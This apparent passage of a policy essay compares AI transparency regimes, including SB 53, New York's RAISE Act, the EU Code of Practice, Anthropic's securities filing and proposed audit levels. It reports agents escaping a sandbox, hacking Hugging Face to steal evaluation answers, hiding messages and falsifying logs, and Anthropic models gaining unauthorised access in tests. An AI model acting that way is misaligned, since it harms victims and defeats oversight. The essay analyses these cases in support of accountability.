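Model cards were meant to expose this kind of failure, which an overall average would have hidden. Rodriguez and colleagues credited OpenAI for publishing the figures and said the company should now investigate the cause and show an improvement. They could not say whether rival classifiers were better, because their makers do not publish model cards.

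OpenAI published the card in the same month as its GPT-6.2 system card, which shows that frontier developers have not all abandoned the older kind of documentation. The program it describes is an image classifier, much more like Mitchell and colleagues' smile detector than a chatbot. The older format may have survived here because the classifier has one task and its errors are easy to count by group.

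The card's readers are also much the same as before. Rodriguez and colleagues expect organisations to use the card to decide how suspicious an image must be before the program flags it, and when a person should check the result. They hope it will point researchers and funders to the weakest areas. The children in the images the program misses stand to benefit if those readers act on the figures, but the children themselves are unlikely to see the card.

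## What the law makes frontier developers tell regulators and the public

The law now requires the largest AI developers to report on the gravest risks from their models. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Officials are among the intended readers under all three laws, but how much they see varies a good deal.

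### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its heaviest duties apply to companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and the reason for the change.

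SB 53 also requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Part of the report resembles an old model card, listing the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer, though the developer has no duty to reply. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law. SB 53 therefore gives large developers a legal reason to cover catastrophic risk in every system card, but not to cover bias.

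The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A frontier model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
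2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

A hiring program that wrongly rejected a million older applicants would not meet this definition, no matter how much income they lost. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides over several years probably wouldn't either, because the law counts only harm from a single incident.

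Anyone can read the frameworks and transparency reports on the developers' websites. A developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It also has to keep the removed text for five years, but it doesn't have to send the full version to anyone. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, does receive a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months.

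Only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Certain employees can sue if the company punishes them for reporting a danger. A person harmed by a model cannot sue under these reporting rules but keeps any rights they have under other laws.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amended version in March 2026. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company can presumably write one set of documents for both.

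The two laws differ mainly in their regulator. New York is creating a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the office can also make rules, whereas SB 53 gives California's emergency office very little power to do so. The choice of regulator may matter more than any difference in wording, because a specialist office has more time to read what developers send it and can ask for better information if the first reports lack detail.

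### The EU and the path of a model report

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold. A risk is systemic if it comes from a model's most advanced capabilities, can spread widely, and could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act does not set a minimum number of deaths. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law, so a bias in a widely used model could in principle qualify, though a bias in one employer's software would not.

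Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that signatories must give the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, a framework that meets set criteria. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but with more discretion.

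Suppose a signatory is about to release a new model. Its report on that model goes through five steps:

1. The developer tests the model for the four named risks and any others it has identified, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
2. It writes a model report on the tests, the safeguards and its reasons for going ahead.
3. It gives the report to the AI Office, normally by the day of release.
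4. The AI Office can request more information or evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules.
5. The developer publishes a summary if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

The public may therefore see a summary or nothing, while officials see the full reasoning. This arrangement is closer to the idea of documents written for regulators than California's system is, because in California most required documents are public and officials read the same redacted versions as everyone else.

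| Question | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which documents must developers write? | A framework and a report on each model | A framework, a transparency report on each model and summaries of risk from internal use | The same as in California |
| Which risks must they cover? | Systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights | Catastrophic risks, as defined above | The same as in California |
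| Which body oversees the reports? | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What does the public get? | A summary, if necessary | The framework and transparency reports, with redactions | The framework and transparency reports |
| Who enforces the rules? | The European Commission | The Attorney General | The new office and the Attorney General |
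| Can a harmed person sue under these reporting rules? | No | No | No |

### An incident in California

The first serious test of incident reporting came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and had turned off some of their safeguards for the evaluation. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Agents running on the models found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the evaluation. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

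Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible. A developer in California has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the attack with the four kinds of incident in that definition.

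| Kind of incident | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals or alters a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), causing death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No; the damage was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No; nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

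It was doubtful that the attack fit the last category, because all of the category's conditions must hold at once. Arnold and Llerena thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to establish. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". A later investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. That is much stronger evidence of deception than was public in July, though it does not show whether catastrophic risk had increased.

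The state learned of the incident through OpenAI's public statement and could not demand more information under SB 53's reporting rules. The investigators had access to OpenAI's records from 18 days and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards or response had worked.

A mandatory report might not have added much. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services could have passed the report to other parts of government, but such reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report that combines incidents and removes identifying details. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to inform Hugging Face, the victim. Members of the public can also report incidents,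 but the office has to review only the reports from developers.

The bill's final wording contributed to this gap. Amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Arnold and Llerena object that if developers must report an incident only after deaths or enormous damage, the government will usually know about it already.

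### Why lawmakers chose disclosure

California first considered stronger rules in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that policymakers knew too little about frontier AI and should adopt policies that generate evidence. Under this "trust but verify" approach, companies would disclose what they know, outsiders would check it, and later laws could build on the results. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded SB 53 along these lines in July 2025.

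SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. An earlier version, described in another analysis by the Assembly committee, would have required outside audits from 2030. The final version only requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and how much those evaluators were involved, so a developer that used none could report that and still comply.

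Lawmakers had a fairly strong argument for keeping some of the reporting confidential. They found that incident reports and assessments of internal use could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident if made public. For example, a detailed account of how agents escaped a sandbox might help someone else exploit the same flaw. Lawmakers also set thresholds for computing power and revenue to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier.

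The expert group that wrote the report included Deborah Raji, who had argued for outside audits on behalf of affected communities, and Anka Reuel, who led the study of reporting on social impact. The group was therefore not made up only of people worried about catastrophe. This is some evidence against the idea that one group of researchers simply replaced another, though the writers' contributions varied and the report does not break them down.

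### Discrimination and the other laws

One objection is that a law about catastrophic risk leaves out most of the harms people already suffer from AI. The usual reply is that other laws deal with those harms. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that most state AI laws and bills focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, which makes the RAISE Act unusual. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists California's laws on companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes, fraud and workers, among other topics. The list does not name discrimination, but some of those laws may still cover it.

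The reply is stronger on the applicant's rights than on her access to information. SB 53 does not take away any age discrimination claim the 54-year-old may have against the supermarket, but her right to sue does not require the developer of the underlying model to publish anything that would help her.

Lawmakers' reasons for SB 53 also support more disclosure about discrimination. If poor information justifies making companies report on catastrophic risk, it could also justify making them report on bias, about which they disclose very little. The case for secrecy would be much weaker for bias than for catastrophic risk, because a table of error rates by race would not help someone plan an attack.

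There are still good reasons to treat the two differently. A society may not recover from an engineered pandemic, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot test every hiring program that other companies build on it. It makes sense to put the duty to test those programs on their makers or the employers who use them, provided that some law does so.

### The first year of SB 53

A dispute over compliance began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards promised in the company's framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework required special protection against misbehaviour by models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed the accusation, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The group's founder said SB 53 demands little, since a company can choose its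 own safety plan and change it later as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

To prove that a company violated its framework, an official needs the framework to contain specific commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were better suited to improving a company's own risk management than to holding it to account, and that it remained legally unclear what would count as a violation of SB 53. Their criteria are demanding for such a young field, but vague commitments are a problem whatever the exact scores.

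Officials have had trouble judging compliance for the same reason. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Enforcement in the Hugging Face case did begin with information that was already public. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

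Bonta sued on 15 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. A court has yet to decide whether this is true. If the case succeeds, it will show that a company's public assurances about safety can be used against it in court, even when the incident did not have to be reported. Because the state is the plaintiff, Hugging Face would need to sue separately for damages.

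*Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most thorough study of the law so far, and is largely a guide to implementing it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. They say California still has to build its capacity to evaluate AI, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. The Hugging Face case supports their point about incident information.

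Carnegie's favourable view of the basic design carries less weight than its criticisms, because Scott Singer was also a lead writer of the expert report behind the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led that report and contributed to the study, has since joined Anthropic. But John Bailey, who is outside this group, also argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that transparency is the right place to start, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

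Stricter rules may follow. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California has since passed two laws on AI auditors. One creates a voluntary system of approved auditors and the other creates a compulsory register of auditors from 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

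On 18 November the state published recommendations that go much further. Under them, the state would set safety standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and make companies report more kinds of incident. Officials could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its successors. The legislature has not yet enacted any of this. If it does, officials will be able to step in before a disaster without relying, as Bonta's lawsuit does, on older laws.

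## Assurance for investors, insurers and business customers

Like officials, investors, insurers and business customers are expert readers who want to know how safe an AI company's models are. Each can withhold money from a company that fails to convince them. If companies now write mainly for experts, their documents should help these readers decide whether to invest, insure or buy.

### Who needs to know what

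Investors want to know what could go wrong at an AI company and what it would cost the company, because they have to price that risk. If a company has a 5% chance of an accident next year that would cost it $20 billion, an investor who knew this might value the company at about $1 billion less, regardless of the harm to others. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) write in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that an AI system's benchmark scores may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors.

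Insurers have to decide what to cover and how much to charge, which is hard for frontier AI because there are few past losses to learn from and a single loss could be enormous. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, while others sell special cover for it. Semafor compares the problem with cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers had little claims history and lost heavily. They later raised premiums, narrowed their cover and used more data.

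A business customer choosing a supplier, such as a hospital, might want to know how often a model makes mistakes in medical notes and whether the developer can keep patients' records safe. System cards help to some extent. The hospital would also want evidence that it chose carefully, in case a patient sues. Brundage and colleagues think a recognised audit could provide that evidence, which might make the patient's case harder to win.

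### Material information

Financial reporting standards require companies to disclose all material information. As Allison-Hope and Wallace explain, information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably influence the decisions of a report's main users.

Whether a fact is material therefore depends on who those users are. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If a company of that size paid $5 million to settle claims that its software had discriminated against older job applicants, that would be about 0.03% of one quarter's revenue. Investors could reasonably ignore the settlement unless it threatened other sales, but it would still matter to the applicants.

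A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement that describes the business and its risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood, or left out a material fact and so misled them. They generally do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If they win, they can recover at least part of what they lost when the shares fell.

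This gives companies a reason to list many risks, because an investor who was warned will find it harder to complain later. But a warning that something might happen can be misleading if it has already happened, so companies also have a reason to disclose past incidents.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, shows how a frontier developer writes about safety for investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The section is also more than twice as long as the average system card that Campsie and colleagues collected.

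Many of the risks in Anthropic's SEC filing are ordinary, such as losing key staff or failing to secure enough computing power. Others would be startling in most companies' filings. Anthropic told investors that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It also called its safeguards "incomplete" and acknowledged that people had bypassed them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

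*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning about the company's own research. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's programming and safety research, so a model that misbehaved inside the company could undermine that work. Models have also become better at evading some safety techniques, and Anthropic said its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

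Mills reports that Anthropic also disclosed actual incidents, in which four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to get administrator access, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

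The filing covers harm to other people mainly as a possible cost to Anthropic. For example, Ortutay quotes a passage saying that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even another developer's, could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that this leaves out the harm the products could do to everyone else. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks he had assembled with Oxfam, and found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI only once and never mentioned the loss of workers' skills.

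Anthropic's prospectus discusses investors' losses, as expected in a document written for them. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served those people. Chakravorti says Anthropic's reports have described effort more than results, and wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement". The people affected cannot enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests, because Delaware lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over it.

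Mowshowitz, who is much more worried about AI catastrophes than most investors, has nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Even a very long risk section can have this fault.

| | Anthropic's securities filing | An Anthropic system card |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | People deciding whether to buy shares | Customers, researchers and officials |
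| Subject | Anything that could make the company worth less | What one or two models can do and how they behave |
| Evidence on safety | Mostly general warnings, with some past incidents | Test results and descriptions of safeguards |
| Outside checks | Accountants audit the financial statements but not the risk warnings | Outside groups run some of the tests |
| If it misleads | Buyers of the shares can sue, generally without proving intent | Officials may be able to sue; investors would usually have to prove intent or recklessness |

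The US Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for the filing's accuracy either, as the cover states. Investors therefore have a legal claim if the safety warnings mislead them, but little assurance beforehand that the warnings are right. They will also have little control over the company, because after the share sale the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and a separate trust will generally choose a majority of the directors.

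Fear of lawsuits can also make companies selective about what they include in their other documents. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

The filing supports the idea that frontier developers write about catastrophic risk for investors, but it is weaker evidence that they write system cards for investors. Anthropic wrote a separate document for investors, and much of a system card's content would not help them price a share.

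### Draft recommendations from the Partnership on AI

Investors also need to compare companies, which is difficult when each company chooses which topics to report on. Earlier in 2026 the Partnership on AI, which had tried to make model documentation normal across the industry, published draft recommendations to help companies decide which information about AI is material enough to include in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. The draft was still open for comment in September, when Allison-Hope and Wallace described it. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it.

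Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that companies too often list their programmes. They say investors would learn more if companies explained where their risks are concentrated, how their strategy compares with their competitors' and who in management and on the board is responsible. They also want companies to report on a regular schedule and to use the same topics and methods each year.

They do not suggest that reports for investors should replace other kinds. They write that civil society organisations need information about a company's effects on people, and that no single report can satisfy everyone. They also point out that a harm to the public can become a risk to investors, as when local opposition to data centres threatens the AI business. This is probably truer of some harms than others, because people can see a data centre and organise against it, while rejected applicants have no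 easy way to find one another.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose giving outsiders an independent check on a developer's claims, which neither securities filings nor system cards provide. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep access to confidential information. They would also examine the whole company, because a well-behaved public model might coexist with a riskier one that only employees use.

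Audits would come in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are rough guesses from the paper, and the dates are its forecasts as of January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors examine | What they could still miss | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Usually one system, with some internal information | Intentional concealment; gaps between paperwork and practice | Already possible |
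| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems, internal records and interviews with staff | Long-running concealment; problems in areas they did not sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including computer hardware, with surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

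Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They acknowledge that work this limited would not count as an audit by some standards in other fields. A company that advertised an AAL-1 audit without explaining the level could therefore be guilty of audit-washing, which is a good reason for their requirement that every report state its level.

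The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. Everyone else would get a public summary of the audit's scope, level and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that the summary was fair.

Auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, including fraud and sexual images made without consent; unintended behaviour by AI systems; failures of information security, including threats to users' privacy; and harm that emerges from people's relationships with AI, including emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm. This is a much broader range than the catastrophic risks that California's SB 53 covers.

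Brundage and colleagues compared their four categories of risk with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI. They found that the categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. But they do not list discrimination as an example in any of the four categories, and they deliberately leave out gradual social changes such as the loss of skills.

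Some of the paper's writers work for organisations that could gain from a market in audits. Two are from the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI, and one is from UL Solutions, a product-testing company. Others work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models. These interests are a reason to examine the argument for the proposal closely, though they do not make the proposal wrong. The paper also has many academic contributors, including Anka Reuel, who led the study of social impact reporting.

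### The case for relying on experts

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many of the facts needed to judge a developer's safety are confidential, and some of them should remain so.
2. It takes expertise to interpret those facts.
3. Companies have too much at stake to grade themselves fairly.
4. Independent experts should therefore examine the facts and report conclusions that others can rely on.

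Some secrecy is hard to avoid, as California's lawmakers also concluded, and outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. But a company may also call a result confidential because it is embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state what they could not examine and why. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditors would hold the refusal against it, and an arbitrator could settle disputes about redactions. These rules would limit the abuse of secrecy if auditors were willing to displease their clients.

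Expertise matters more for detecting whether a model has hidden its abilities during a test than for deciding which harms an audit should look for, since people who have lost a job or a benefit because of AI may know more about those harms than an engineer does. Brundage and colleagues would draw audit criteria from laws, industry practice, companies' own policies and the work of experts. They want the process to involve stakeholders and would allow civil society experts to join audits, but they do not reserve a role for affected people. An auditor could follow their plan conscientiously without ever checking whether a model treats people differently by age.

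A defender of expert audits could reply that specialists can apply criteria that other people have chosen. This seems a good answer, but as with other kinds of assurance, it works only if those people are involved before the audit begins.

There is a strong case against letting companies assess themselves. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a similar conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

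Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor's fee not depend on the result, that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that people who move between companies and auditors wait before working on an audit. They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the company. The trial of environmental auditors that Raji and colleagues cited suggests that paying auditors from a common fund would help. Yet Brundage and colleagues would ban payment by the audited company only at AAL-3 and above, and only AAL-1 audits were possible when they wrote.

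### When investors' interests diverge from the public's

Even an honest and accurate audit may do more for investors than for the public. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $50 million and reduce the chance of a certain accident by one percentage point. If the accident would do $10 billion of damage, the safeguard is worth $100 million to society. But if the company could never be liable for more than $2 billion, the safeguard would save its shareholders only $20 million on average, so they might prefer to do without it even if they understood the risk perfectly.

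Insurance might not close this gap. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer", and possibly not even the whole industry, might have enough money to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. So an insurer may have more reason to ask about biased hiring software, whose claims it can estimate, than about an engineered pandemic. Financial readers therefore do not necessarily push companies to write about catastrophes.

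Brundage and colleagues accept that market pressure may not be enough, because some developers sell little to businesses and some may gain by cutting corners. They recommend that governments require audits when buying AI, especially for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and discuss a wider legal requirement as a further step.

Another argument for checking companies in advance is that redress after a catastrophe would come too late. If an AI-assisted pandemic killed millions, lawsuits could not undo the deaths, and the developer and its insurers might both be unable to pay compensation. Many industries accepted strict oversight only after people had died. After a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, the United States required medicines to be approved before sale. Brundage and colleagues hope that AI companies will accept audits without first having a disaster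 of their own.

This is a convincing reason to spend heavily on prevention, but redress is no less important for harms that can still be put right. Brundage and colleagues themselves want clear rules on who is liable for harm from AI.

### The proposed standards body

By September 2026, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release, according to CNN, as cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted an American-led organisation similar to FINRA, the private body that regulates stockbrokers in the United States under government supervision.

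OpenAI also backed a House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. According to Mowshowitz, the filing indicates that Anthropic will do this unilaterally but will adopt the rest of Amodei's plan for slowing AI development only if the whole industry does. Elon Musk wanted rival companies to test one another's models. Rivals would have the expertise but would hardly be independent, since each would gain from finding fault with a competitor or from agreeing to be lenient with each other.

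Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine each company as well as its models, because model tests cannot establish whether a company protects its secrets or follows its own safety rules. A separate non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Governments would approve the body's standards. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, which would at least leave room for people who represent those affected.

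Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wanted common standards of measurement, a way to report failed checks to the relevant outsiders, and a duty to fix the faults. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. The AI companies' version was still under discussion in September. Without similar legal backing, a developer that failed its test could release the model anyway.

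## Whether system cards are a form of ethics-washing

A frontier developer that publishes a system card publicly claims to act responsibly and usually gains something by doing so, which meets two of the three conditions for ethics-washing. The third is that neither the claim nor any procedure behind it binds the company's decisions, and the evidence on this is mixed. Some safety thresholds have changed how a company released a model, but the bias results in the same documents may have no effect on a release.

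### Claims and benefits

Developers openly present safety as a selling point. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its president, Daniela Amodei, told the audience at the Nasdaq exchange that a "safety-first" culture set the company apart. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

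If that plan works, safer companies will win more customers, so Anthropic intends to benefit. This isn't suspicious in itself. A drug manufacturer profits from a successful clinical trial, and that doesn't make the trial a sham. Publishing a card can also help a developer comply with California's SB 53. Nearly every frontier card, including the honest ones, therefore meets the conditions about claims and benefits.

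### The language of safety

Some critics think the word "safety" crowds out questions of justice. The most detailed evidence comes from Wilfley and colleagues, who studied OpenAI's public language from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted words for 75 concepts in each year's web articles, used software to group related phrases, and read the items that mentioned ethics. The table gives some of their counts.

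| Word | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Safe or safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |

OpenAI rarely used the word "ethics" to make a point. The article that used it most was about a new compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included it. OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in research publications, where it appeared in 31 of 180, often because OpenAI had written them with outsiders.

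Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, which favoured technical staff over social scientists and affected communities. They call this ethics-washing. But by their own counts, OpenAI hardly mentioned ethics in 2019 either, when it already used "safe" and "safety" about sixty times as often, so "safety" probably did not replace an older vocabulary of ethics on the website. A company can also report on discrimination without using the word "ethics", so counts of "bias" and "discrimination" would better test whether attention to justice declined.

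Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that since its first safety policy Anthropic has concentrated on possible future catastrophes and neglected harm from current technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She also accuses the company of using a "veneer of safety" in its marketing. In a November 2026 WIRED article listed on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, Khlaaf points to risk assessment as an established field with its own rigorous methods.

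Khlaaf was discussing the policy, but her argument also applies to the risk reports, because the policy determines which risks they cover. Her argument is a serious objection to Anthropic's priorities, but it is weaker as a charge of ethics-washing, since Anthropic states that the policy covers only catastrophic risk. The charge would be stronger if Anthropic cited the policy as proof that its products treat people fairly.

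### The developer's choice of tests

A developer also chooses the evidence, and it can choose weak evidence even when its conclusion is right. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

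METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An ordinary reader, who could not run such tests, would have had to accept or reject a poorly supported claim that was probably true.

A sound safety test can mislead too, if a developer presents a gain in general capability as progress on safety. Richard Ren and colleagues described this problem in a 2024 paper, *Safetywashing*. They combined many models' results on tests of skills such as mathematics and general knowledge into one capability score per model, then calculated how closely those scores correlated with the same models' results on each safety test. A correlation near 1 means the models that score as safest are also the most capable. A correlation near 0 means the test measures something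 other than capability, and a negative one means more capable models tend to score as less safe.

Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting general gains in capability as progress on safety. They found that scores on a popular test of truthfulness correlated highly with general capability, while scores on a test of whether models lack knowledge useful for making weapons had a strongly negative correlation with it.

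Suppose a developer's old model avoids common misconceptions in 80% of its answers and its new model in 90%. The developer might report this in the system card as a safety improvement, even though it did no safety work and only trained a larger model. The improvement is real, since users get more accurate answers, but readers may wrongly infer that safety research is keeping up with the dangers of larger models.

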